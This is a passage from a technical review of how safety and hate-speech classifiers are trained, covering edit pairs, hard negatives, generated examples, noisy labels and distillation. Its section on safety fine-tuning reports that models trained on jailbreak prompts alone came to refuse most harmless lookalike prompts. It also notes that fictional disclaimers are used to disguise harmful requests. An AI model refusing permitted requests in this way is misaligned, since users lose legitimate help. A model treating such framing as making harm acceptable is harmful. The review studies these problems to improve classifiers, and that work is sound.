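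Some of this may come from classifiers flagging more posts of every kind, which a higher threshold could undo. That is a harder way to explain the results on posts from the same source as the training data. On posts with gender words, the false-positive rate of logistic regression for sexism rose from 24% to 44%, while its false-negative rate stayed at 26%. For hate speech, both of its error rates at least doubled. These classifiers had become worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. However, the comparison puts the pairs at a slight disadvantage because they had replaced original posts from that source.

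#### What the edits changed

Sen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the type of edit. A construct-driven edit changes a defining feature of what the classifier should detect (gender words for sexism, identity terms for hate speech). For example, one edit in the data changes "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". A construct-agnostic edit makes a more general change, such as adding a negation. About 79% of the sexism edits add or remove a gender word.

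In a pair like this, "females" appears only in the sexist sentence, so training keeps raising its weight, as it did for "read" in the pair about an ex-partner's messages. These edits strengthen the word's association with harm by removing it from the harmless text, whereas hard negatives keep it there and weaken the association. Most mentions of gender aren't sexist, although, as Sen and colleagues point out, gender words help to identify sexism.

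To test this explanation, they trained more classifiers on data in which a fifth of the examples had been edited, using only one kind of edit for each classifier. Construct-driven edits led to the highest false-positive rates for both tasks on HateCheck, but on the tweets this was clear only for hate speech.

The one row in the table that improves also fits this explanation. About 55% of the hate-speech edits change emotional words, while only 23% change identity terms, so many pairs have the same identity term in both posts, and BERT learned to classify sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. It may also have helped that Bertie Vidgen worked on both the training data and HateCheck.

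Sen and colleagues recommend mixing the two kinds of edit. For hate speech on HateCheck, the mixture lowered the false-positive rate without lowering F1. On posts from the training source, BERT's false-positive rate for hate speech was 2% with the mixture and 8% with construct-driven edits, but with only 40 harmless posts in that test, this is a difference of one false alarm versus three. For sexism, the rates on 385 harmless posts were 25% with the mixture and 29% with construct-driven edits. The mixture seems to help, but the evidence comes from one study with fairly small tests.

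### Keeping the context around an identity term

A different remedy is to change identity terms only where the rest of the sentence allows it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues developed a version of this for swaps that are supposed to keep the label, in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021). If a hateful post tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves it hateful in the same way. Replacing "Mexicans" with "women" produces a sentence that hardly makes sense, and a classifier shouldn't have to score it the same as the original.

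Their method replaces each identity term with others from a list of 77 and asks the language model GPT-2 how likely each new sentence is. It keeps a swap only if the new sentence is at least as likely as the original. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ · (sum of |z(original) − z(swapped)|)

where z is the number that the classifier converts into a score, and λ sets how strongly training penalises a difference between a sentence and its swaps.

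The researchers tested this with BERT on about 27,000 posts from the social network Gab and 11,000 from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. To measure bias, they computed the false-positive rate for each identity term on harmless *New York Times* sentences and took the standard deviation across terms. This spread fell from 6.6 to 2.4 for the Gab classifier and from 11.5 to 2.0 for Stormfront. F1 stayed at 73.3 on Gab and rose from 78.5 to 82.0 on Stormfront. An older method that used every possible swap in harmless posts lowered F1 on both datasets and slightly increased the spread on Gab.

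This is encouraging, but a small spread means only that the classifier treats the terms alike. If it flagged 30% of harmless sentences about every group, the spread would be zero. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues don't report the overall false-positive rate, which rose in the experiments on pairs, and they didn't test label-flipping edits. GPT-2 is also a rough measure of context. When human annotators, who also wrote the study, chose the better of two swaps, GPT-2 matched their choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

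Guessing the context can create bias, even if the guess is usually right. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows this with a classifier that judges whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's opinion of the product should not affect that judgment, so editors rewrite each review as if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion and keep the label.

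Suppose that 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic, and that half of each group like the product. Straightforward reviewers write positive reviews if they like it and negative ones if they don't. Sarcastic reviewers write positive reviews if they dislike it and neutral ones if they like it. An editor who sees a positive review will assume that the reviewer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time, and will write a negative version. The classifier then learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the opposite opinion would have produced a neutral review. Because no editor writes a neutral version, the classifier can still treat a neutral tone as a sign of an unhelpful review.

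The rarer reading can matter a lot in moderation, for example when someone quotes a slur that was aimed at them. Mouli and colleagues propose that editors work through all the likely contexts, perhaps with suggestions from the developer. They prove that guessing can fail but report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how well this remedy works or how much effort it adds to each edit.

### Clues that the editors never change

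In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) argue that training on pairs of original and edited texts teaches a model to ignore whatever the editors left unchanged, including useful clues.

Here is a small example with prompts about tracking a phone. There are 100 harmful prompts, all of which ask for secrecy, and 100 harmless ones, none of which do. Someone else's phone is involved in 80 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones. The phone's owner is therefore a useful clue, although it doesn't decide the label. Editors now flip every label by adding or removing the request for secrecy. "How do I secretly track my wife's phone?" becomes "How do I track my wife's phone with her agreement?" They never change whose phone it is, which gives these counts:

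| Training prompts | Harmful prompts about someone else's phone | Harmless prompts about someone else's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Edited versions | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

If every prompt starts with a score of 0.5, the total gradient for the clue "someone else's phone" over the original prompts is 80 × (−0.5) + 20 × 0.5 = −30, so training raises its weight. Adding the edited versions makes the total 100 × (−0.5) + 100 × 0.5 = 0, so the weight doesn't change.

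The loss affects requests for secrecy in words that the classifier hasn't learned, such as "so that nothing shows up on her end". A classifier trained on the originals could still use the fact that the phone belongs to someone else, but one trained on the pairs would have no clue to use. Pairs remove shortcuts in the same way, and the training data doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a useful clue that nobody happened to edit.

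Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, training on edited pairs can be worse than training without them if the edited clues carry too little of the useful signal. They put the limit at about 77% of that signal, although their stated assumptions seem to give 50%. *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) describes the same fault and calls it myopia.

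#### Testing one kind of edit at a time

Joshi and He then sorted the label-flipping edits to SNLI, the language-inference dataset that Huang and colleagues also used, by what the editors had done. They trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The accuracy on test examples with each kind of edit was:

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
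|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced or inserted words improves accuracy on the same kind of edit by more than 4 points. Of the 15 results on other kinds of edit, 11 are worse than with ordinary data. The largest drop is 14 points, for a model trained on insertions and tested on negation. Training on replaced phrases does the least damage, probably because this broad category includes many smaller changes.

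Training on edits worked much better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Models trained with one kind of edit beat the ordinary baseline in 10 of the 12 tests on other kinds. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the ordinary questions may have kept the models using other clues. If so, a developer who adds a modest number of pairs to a large safety dataset faces less risk than the SNLI results suggest.

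#### Shortcuts that get stronger

Huang and colleagues had suspected that the SNLI edits strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He confirmed this by counting the examples. Among hypotheses with a negation word, contradictions were already the largest group in the seed data, and the edits raised their share further. Joshi and He then tested the models on examples where a negation word doesn't signal a contradiction. On one such test, accuracy was 49.6% with the edits and 57.5% with ordinary data. On another, the figures were 55.7% and 63.3%.

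The edits also strengthened the association between entailment and hypotheses that reuse nearly all of the premise's words. This did no visible harm, but only because both models already scored below 10% on the test for that shortcut.

#### How well more varied edits work

The usual answer is to vary the edits so that every useful clue changes in some pairs. Joshi and He tested this on SNLI with the total fixed at 1,400 examples. They started with only insertions and added one kind of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI, the unfamiliar dataset, rose as the variety grew. Collecting more edits from crowdworkers worked less well. Above about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results on MNLI than the edited data did, which suggests that the workers kept making the same few kinds of change.

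Language models might supply the missing variety. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two smaller models, again for sexism and hate speech and with equal amounts of training data. On posts from other sources, the best fine-tuned sexism classifier was trained on a mixture of human and machine edits, while the best one for hate speech was trained on human edits alone. ChatGPT's edits came a close second to the human ones. The two smaller models often changed a post too little to flip its label, so their edits entered the training data mislabeled.

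One of ChatGPT's edits shows why a mixture might reduce bias. It changed a sexist sentence about female engineering teachers to express no preference between female and male teachers, so the harmless version keeps the gender word. But the study's main measure is macro-F1, which also rose in the 2022 experiments while false alarms increased, so it can't show whether the mixture prevents false alarms.

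Larger edits are another possibility, because they change several clues at once. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite texts more freely and found that this improved sentiment classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar data. In some settings, the rewrites helped more than human edits did. The mirrors in *HaloGuard 1.0* are similarly loose, but its developers didn't compare them with minimal edits.

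### Training on the hardest attacks

Pairs include a harmless text for every harmful one, but a developer who mines only missed attacks collects only harmful texts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) show how training on only harmful texts can affect a chat model. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, not to label them, so the results apply to classifiers only by analogy.

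The researchers took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get past a model's safety training) and sampled 64 answers per prompt from each model they wanted to improve. Three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and a prompt's hardness is the share of its answers voted harmful. The researchers kept prompts with at least one harmful and one safe answer, which left 2,388 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 2,488 for a 3-billion-parameter one. They then fine-tuned each model on the hardest half of its prompts, using one of the model's own safe answers to each prompt as the target.

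For comparison, they trained other versions on a random half. In a second pair of versions, they alternated the harmful prompts one to one with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak test set, and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. The lookalikes come from two test sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix:

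| Model and training | Successful attacks | Refused lookalikes, WildJailbreak | Refused lookalikes, WildGuardMix | Refused plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half with lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half with lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
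| 3 billion, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half with lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Random half with lookalikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone cut successful attacks from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless lookalikes from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models had learned to refuse almost anything that looks like a jailbreak. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase, because training a control version on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of the lookalikes by at most 10 percentage points.

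The difficulty of the prompts isn't the main cause either. The random half produced nearly as many refusals as the hardest half, and slightly more on one of the four comparisons. Both halves consist of prompts that the model had failed at least once, so comparing them can't show whether errors do more damage than other harmful prompts. Gupta and colleagues could have tested this by training a version on some of the roughly 2,500 prompts that the model had never failed, but they didn't. The most likely explanation is that every example that looked like a jailbreak had a safe answer, usually a refusal, as its target.

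#### Adding the harmless side

The remedy is to treat harmful and harmless prompts alike, which this experiment tests directly. Mixing in harmless lookalikes one to one reduced refusals of lookalikes to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, a large improvement on training with harmful prompts alone, but the rate of successful attacks rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Both models still refused far more lookalikes than before any training. On attacks from WildGuardMix, the larger model trained on the random half with lookalikes did slightly worse than the original (4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 3.2%), despite refusing more lookalikes.

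Once the training mixture includes the lookalikes, the choice of harmful prompts matters more. A model trained on the hardest half lets through about 3 points fewer attacks on WildJailbreak than one trained on the random half, but it refuses 11 to 19 points more lookalikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier attacks in the random half help the model draw finer distinctions. The real difference may be larger, because the random half also contains about half of the hardest prompts. But each version seems to come from a single training run on one family of models. For a product with few attackers, 3 points of protection would not justify 11 to 19 points of extra refusals.

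A safety classifier normally trains on both labels, so it's unlikely to err as badly as a chat model that sees only refusals. It can still err in the same direction if one kind of text appears mostly under the harmful label. *HaloGuard 1.0*'s early classifier flagged Chinese small talk after training on translations of harmful prompts alone. Lenin and colleagues trained a classifier on additional safe answers without matching harmful ones, and it erred in the opposite direction. Balancing the labels within each topic or style seems to matter at least as much as balancing them overall.

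### Traces of the generator

Even when harmful and harmless texts match in topic and number, they can differ in whether a person or a language model wrote them. Suppose a language model wrote 800 of a dataset's 1,000 harmful prompts but only 100 of its 1,000 harmless ones. A classifier that only recognised machine-written text would flag 900 prompts and be right about 89% of them. In use, it would flag prompts that people had polished with a chatbot.

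Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, found a severe form of this problem in document search. A search model learns to rank documents that answer a query above documents that don't. A hard negative here is a document that looks relevant but lacks the answer. Developers usually mine these from the document collection, and they can also have a language model write them. The researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 15 mined negatives per query, on generated ones, or on 15 mined and 3 generated ones. The results are NDCG@10 scores, which measure the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 100:

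| Negatives | mMARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined only | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, simply mixed | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Both, with the researchers' remedy | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

The model became almost useless when all its negatives were generated. The relevant documents all came from the collection and a language model had written all the irrelevant ones, so the model could succeed in training by detecting machine writing. That skill doesn't help in a search through real documents. Even adding three generated negatives to 15 mined ones lowered the score on three of the four tests.

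Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in two ways. They grouped the documents by meaning and found that about 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained no other kind of document. Many of these were vague or off topic. They also tracked training, during which the generated negatives soon became easy for the model and their weight in the loss fell more than a thousandfold, while the mined negatives stayed difficult. Yet the gradients from the generated negatives remained large and pointed less and less in the direction that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

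Speech data has a similar problem. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), software that converts a recording to another voice also changes rhythm and speaking rate, so the original and converted recordings differ in more than the speaker's identity. The survey also reports that adding accented speech to the training data improves recognition only for the accents added.

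The remedy in the search study has two parts. First, a language model lists the requirements that a relevant document meets, then writes a version that fails one of them, in the style of real documents from the collection. This reduced the share of generated negatives that formed their own clusters from 24% to 3%. Second, a penalty during training keeps the generated negatives from bunching at similar scores, which would let the model separate them as a group. On TriviaQA, mined negatives alone gave a score of 56.8. The new writing method raised this to 57.6, the penalty with the original generated negatives gave 57.1, and the two together gave 59.0.

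Better writing doesn't remove the traces completely. Training on the improved negatives alone still left the score close to zero on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The full remedy works on all four tests, but only in search. Its penalty compares a query with many documents at once, so a safety classifier that scores one text at a time would need a different version.

Safety classifiers may also be less vulnerable. *HarmAug*'s student classifier became better at ranking the real user prompts in ToxicChat after training on generated harmful prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on machine-like style. A simpler precaution is to have the same model write both the harmful and the harmless examples, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does. This should keep the writer's style from predicting the label, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

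## Whether the mined mistakes are really mistakes

Some of the labels that developers use to find a classifier's mistakes are wrong. If the label is wrong and the classifier is right, the classifier's answer is counted as a mistake, and training on that example teaches it the labeller's error. Wrong labels are much more common among apparent mistakes than in the dataset as a whole, and their share of the apparent mistakes grows as the classifier improves.

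### How wrong labels pile up

Suppose that 3% of the labels on 10,000 texts are wrong and that the classifier is right about 95% of the texts when judged against the truth. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the errors in the labels. With two possible labels, apparent mistakes come from two places:

- The classifier gets 5% of the 9,700 correctly labelled texts wrong, which gives 485 real mistakes.
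- It gets 95% of the 300 wrongly labelled texts right, which gives 285 false ones.

The developer therefore collects 770 apparent mistakes, of which 285, or 37%, are bad labels. On the other 15 wrongly labelled texts, the classifier makes the same error as the label, so nothing looks amiss. If n is the share of wrong labels and a is the classifier's accuracy, the share of bad labels among apparent mistakes is

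n · a / [n · a + (1 − n)(1 − a)]

When the classifier is 99% accurate, only 97 of the mined mistakes are real. The other 297, or 75% of the total, are correct predictions counted as mistakes because the labels are wrong. As mining improves the classifier, a growing share of the examples it collects from the same pool will therefore be mislabeled.

For safety data, 3% may be too low. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026), five language models labeled chatbot answers about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. If every answer has one correct label, one model in each disagreement must be wrong, so a pair's average error rate is at least half its disagreement rate, or 5–10%. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, wrong labels would account for half of the apparent mistakes if 5% of labels are wrong,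 and 68% if 10% are wrong. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may agree more often.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A text that confuses a labeller may confuse the classifier too, and a classifier trained on the labels will learn their systematic mistakes. Here is the same calculation, still with 3% of labels wrong, for classifiers that get fewer of the wrongly labelled texts right:

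| Classifier's accuracy | Wrongly labelled texts it gets right | Bad labels among apparent mistakes | Real mistakes hidden by a matching wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% (independent) | 37% | 3% |
| 95% | 80% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 99% | 99% (independent) | 75% | 3% |
| 99% | 80% | 86% | 60% |

Mining can't find a mistake that the labellers also made, so the more the classifier's errors overlap with theirs, the more real mistakes mining misses. If the classifier makes more errors than the labellers, greater overlap raises the proportion of apparent mistakes that are real. If it makes fewer, greater overlap lowers that proportion, because it hides more of the classifier's few real mistakes. If the error rates are equal, half of the apparent mistakes are bad labels regardless of overlap.

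*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often labels are wrong among the images that classifiers get wrong. It used 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset that people have relabelled twice. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That rises to 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a common classifier, gets wrong, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main test get wrong. These numbers imply that ResNet-50 chose the same wrong label as the dataset for over a third of the mislabelled images. With 1,000 classes to choose from, that would almost never happen by chance, so the classifier's errors are strongly correlated with the dataset's.

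Another 26% of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong show several objects, so more than one label is defensible. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object in which no classifier names anything present, the kind of image someone looking for hard examples would want.

Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label. In the lowest-ranked group, which was about as large as the set that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 58% of the images had wrong labels. This supports two precautions described earlier: Ilin and colleagues discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss, and Liu and colleagues dropped the examples that their guard always got wrong. Both precautions remove some real failures, but they also remove many bad labels. The share of bad labels will differ for safety data, which has two labels instead of 1,000.

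Human review seems to reduce the share of wrong labels among mined mistakes. To build ImageNet-A, a test set of hard images, researchers collected images that a classifier got wrong and then had people select the clear ones. One annotator who relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels found about 10% of them wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. When Guo applied the same mining rule to ImageNet without the human selection, 24.1% of the resulting images had wrong labels. The two sets contain different images, so the comparison is rough.

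### Relabel, clarify or train

An apparent mistake can be a wrong label, a text on which the policy is unclear, or a real error by the classifier. The developer should correct wrong labels, clarify the policy where it is unclear, and train only on the real errors. Training on an unclear case teaches the classifier an answer that nobody has decided is right. Relabelling a real error removes a useful example and makes the classifier look better than it is.

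Real errors can be a small minority of a model's apparent mistakes. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a study of how to tell when a reasoning model is sure of its answer, audited 1,384 answers that its method accepted as confident. Of these, 54 were graded as wrong on the benchmarks. In 30 cases the answer key or the automatic grading was at fault, and in 16 a reasonable expert could have defended either answer. Only 8 were real errors. This is close to what the formula predicts for a very accurate model, though these were reasoning questions, not safety labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* likewise attributes most of its guard's apparent misses, but few of its apparent false alarms, to wrong labels. If this is right, training on all the apparent mistakes would have made the guard stricter towards harmless prompts.

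Oesterling and colleagues look more closely at why annotators disagree, using 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled by 123 people. For each annotator, they train a simple model to predict that person's labels from the concepts present in a conversation, such as a weapon or the chatbot changing the subject. They then compare these models with one trained on safety experts' labels.

Some annotators misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's answer, but they marked safe answers as unsafe when the user had asked for something harmful. Clearer instructions and relabelling can fix this. Others marked answers as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts called these answers safe, but the policy doesn't say whether changing the subject is enough, so a developer would have to add a rule.

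Writing a new rule sometimes means choosing between values. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, annotators with a college education tended to call the answer unsafe, perhaps because it resembles medical advice, while those with less education tended to call it safe. A majority vote reduces these judgments to a single label, which doesn't show whether annotators disagreed over values or someone made a slip.

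Relabelling by a stronger model has a similar problem. For *Protect* (2025), a guard for business applications, a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing texts that had been marked as violations. *Protect* treats these changes as corrections, but two language models can disagree on 10–20% of safety labels, so a good part of the 21% may come from the teacher reading the policy differently. A fixed rule is safer when a text's source already determines its label. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues use such rules to overrule their teacher on datasets that contain only harmful prompts.

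### A third label for disputed texts

Alibaba's Qwen team tries to find the disputed texts automatically. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards with a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. The training data contains more than 1.19 million examples but few with this label, so the developers add it as follows:

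1. They split the data into two halves, A and B.
2. They train two models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is strict and the other permissive.
3. Both models label every text in B. If they agree, their verdict becomes the label, and if they disagree, the text becomes "controversial".
4. They repeat the process with models trained on B to label A.

Using separate halves matters because a model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones, and would then reproduce them.

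If a model estimates probabilities well, doubling the number of unsafe examples in its training data doubles the odds it assigns to "unsafe". At a threshold of 0.5, it then flags every text whose original probability of being unsafe was above 1/3. Doubling the safe examples instead raises that cutoff to 2/3, so the two models label texts between 1/3 and 2/3 differently. The developers choose the actual ratios of safe to unsafe examples with a validation set. They report that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then write that the strict model was the one with extra safe examples. The strict model probably had extra unsafe ones.

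A probability near the middle can mean that people disagree about a text or that the model hasn't learned to classify it, and the method doesn't distinguish the two. Along with a joke that moderators argue about, it could label a harmful request in financial jargon "controversial", when the model actually needs more training on requests in that jargon.

The finished guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The developers compared the 4-billion-parameter version with one trained without the third label. These are F1 scores for prompts:

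| Test | Without the third label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all seven tests | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Neither mode beats the ordinary version on average, but choosing the better mode for each test raises the average to 89.4. ToxicChat and OpenAI's set follow permissive policies and Aegis follows a strict one, so much of the apparent error on these tests was a difference over policy. An operator who knows which policy applies can choose a mode in advance and get this benefit, but the guard hasn't become better at applying any single policy. On chatbot answers, strict mode does improve the average, from 82.2 to 83.1, mostly because of a gain on a test of models' written reasoning.

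The developers' other remedy for label noise is label distillation. They split the data in half again and use models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Average F1 on prompts rises by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, and on answers by 0.50 and 0.76. The whole strict-mode gain on prompts comes from ToxicChat, because the changes on the other six tests cancel out. The developers attribute the gains to removing noisy labels. That may be right, but relabelling also makes the data more consistent with one model's judgement, and consistent labels are easier to learn even if some are wrong. Qwen models also produced the original labels for the unannotated part of the data, so the teacher may share their mistakes.

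### When the teacher decides what counts as an error

Distillation is based on the assumption that a student model gains from its teacher's knowledge. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested this with image, audio and very small language models, training more than 4,000 models. In most of the experiments, the student had the same design and starting point as its teacher, so it was capable of copying the teacher exactly.

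They compared distillation with two controls. One was a model that learned from the correct labels alone, without a teacher. The other trained exactly like a distilled student, but with the teacher's probabilities replaced by equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the example. The best accuracy of each kind, averaged over ten runs with one teacher, was:

| Task | No teacher | Real teacher | Equal probabilities |
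|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Small images (TinyImageNet, augmented training) | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommands) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

Equal probabilities do better than the real teacher on all four tasks. Mixing them with the correct labels helps prevent the student from becoming overconfident, which seems to explain much of the benefit usually credited to distillation. But giving them too much weight lowers accuracy, which fell to 40% on the small images when equal probabilities made up 90% of the target.

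When the students did learn something from the teacher, they picked up its errors disproportionately. When they relied most heavily on the augmented TinyImageNet teachers, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 percentage points over the better control, far more than it raised agreement with the right ones. Some of this gap is expected, because independently trained models already agree on most of the answers the teacher gets right, so that agreement has little room to rise. Even so, the distilled student makes mistakes that it probably wouldn't have made alone. The researchers also planted a specific error in one teacher, and its student copied it.

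None of these models was a safety classifier, and a large guard may have learned much that a small student hasn't. But the finding matters for error mining because the teacher often supplies the training labels and also determines which of the student's verdicts count as wrong. If a teacher classifies 95% of 10,000 texts correctly, a student classifies 90% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 1,400 texts. The teacher will be wrong on 450 of those, or 32%.

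Now suppose the student has already copied half of the teacher's 500 errors. They disagree on 1,000 texts, and the teacher is wrong on 250 of these. Both are wrong on another 250, which mining never finds because the two models agree. If training then removes every disagreement, the student's accuracy rises to 95%, but it now makes all 500 of the teacher's errors and the developer counts no errors. Further rounds can't help unless the labels come from a source other than the teacher.

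The student also loses any advantage it had over the teacher. The half-billion-parameter student of da Cruz Filho and colleagues wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, while its teacher flagged 4.8%. If that teacher had also picked out the student's mistakes, every harmless prompt that only the teacher flagged would have counted as a student error to correct. A developer can estimate how often this happens by having people review a sample of the disagreements. They would also need to review a sample of the agreements to find errors that both models make.

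### Checking examples that a model wrote

Generated examples can also be mislabelled, because the label is chosen first and the text may not match it. Oesterling and colleagues ran into this problem when testing their models of annotators. They took texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe, identified the features that seemed responsible, and asked GPT-4o to make the smallest edit that would change the verdict. Many of the edits were sensible, such as replacing a dangerous item with a harmless one or removing the name of a chemical. In some cases, however, GPT-4o left the content unchanged and only added a note that the description was fictional and that nobody should try it in real life.

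The researchers were testing explanations, not building training data. But if a developer used such an edit as the harmless half of a counterfactual pair, the two texts would differ only in the note, so the classifier would learn that a disclaimer makes dangerous instructions harmless. People already often use fictional framing to disguise harmful requests.

*BARRED* tries to catch mismatched labels through a debate between copies of a model. A generator receives a target label and writes a borderline example to fit it, along with its reasoning. An advocate then argues for the target label and never changes its position. Two judges assess the example independently, read the arguments, and can revise their verdicts in a second round. The example enters the training data only if both judges' final verdicts match the target label. Otherwise the generator rewrites it in response to the judges'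 objections, keeping the target label, and the debate starts again. After a set number of failures, the developers discard the example.

In one case, the policy concerned users who repeat the same message three times, and the target label was "no violation". The generated user asked whether adding more bets to a combined wager increases the payout, whether it decreases the payout, and then whether removing some lowers it. One judge thought these were rephrasings of one question. In response, the generator deleted the second question and added an unrelated one at the end, which made the example fit its label but removed the difficulty. When judges disagree because the policy is unclear, the debate tends to replace the disputed example with an easier one without clarifying the policy.

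The developers compared guards trained on data with different checks:

| Check on the generated examples | Accuracy, human-curated test | Accuracy, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| One model reviews and revises its own example | 53% | 65% |

The debate raises accuracy on the human-curated test by 27 points. The developers kept the tests roughly balanced between the two labels, so 58% and 53% are not far above guessing. The synthetic test comes from a process similar to the one that produced the training data, so the 99% is weaker evidence of performance in real use.

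Removing the check also removes the rewriting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But self-review includes rewriting and did no better than no check, so the judges' separate assessments probably matter. The developers didn't test a simple vote among several models, like the one Choi and colleagues used for *ExpGuard*, so the benefit may come more from having several opinions than from the debate.

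The same model, GPT-5-mini, serves as the generator, the advocate and both judges, so an error that all its copies share will pass the check. An advocate that never concedes could also persuade a judge to drop a correct objection. Shared errors don't seem to have limited the students much in these tests. On the human-curated test for health advice, GPT-5-mini scored 73% when it classified the texts directly, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, scored 89%. On the other three tasks, the two models scored within 2 points of each other. The students may have done better on health advice because the generator writes each text to fit a known label, which is often easier than labelling an existing text.

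## Whose mistakes are used, and how long they stay useful

A stronger model can learn almost as much from a weaker model's mistakes as from its own, and in the most direct comparison, training on the weaker model's mistakes did less harm to its performance on ordinary examples. Training every classifier on its own latest mistakes still seems reasonable, because even correctly labelled mistakes can become less useful when a developer replaces the model that made them. The new model may already get most of those texts right.

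### Why a weaker model's mistakes can help

In the earlier example, 100 training prompts contain "malware", 90 harmful and 10 harmless. A weak classifier that relies only on that word flags all 100 and is wrong about the 10 harmless ones. If training then counts each of those 10 prompts nine times, the harmless group counts as much as the harmful one, and the word no longer predicts harm. This has the same effect as adding 80 hard negatives, but the developer doesn't need to know which word caused the mistakes.

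A stronger classifier might not reveal these prompts, because it can memorise the ten exceptions and get them right in training while still relying on the word for new prompts.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a method on this idea. They train a first model only briefly, so that it learns the easy patterns without memorising the exceptions. The training examples that it gets wrong form the error set. They then train a second model to minimise

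λ · (sum of losses on the error set) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

where λ is the number of times that each mistake counts. With λ = 1, this is ordinary training.

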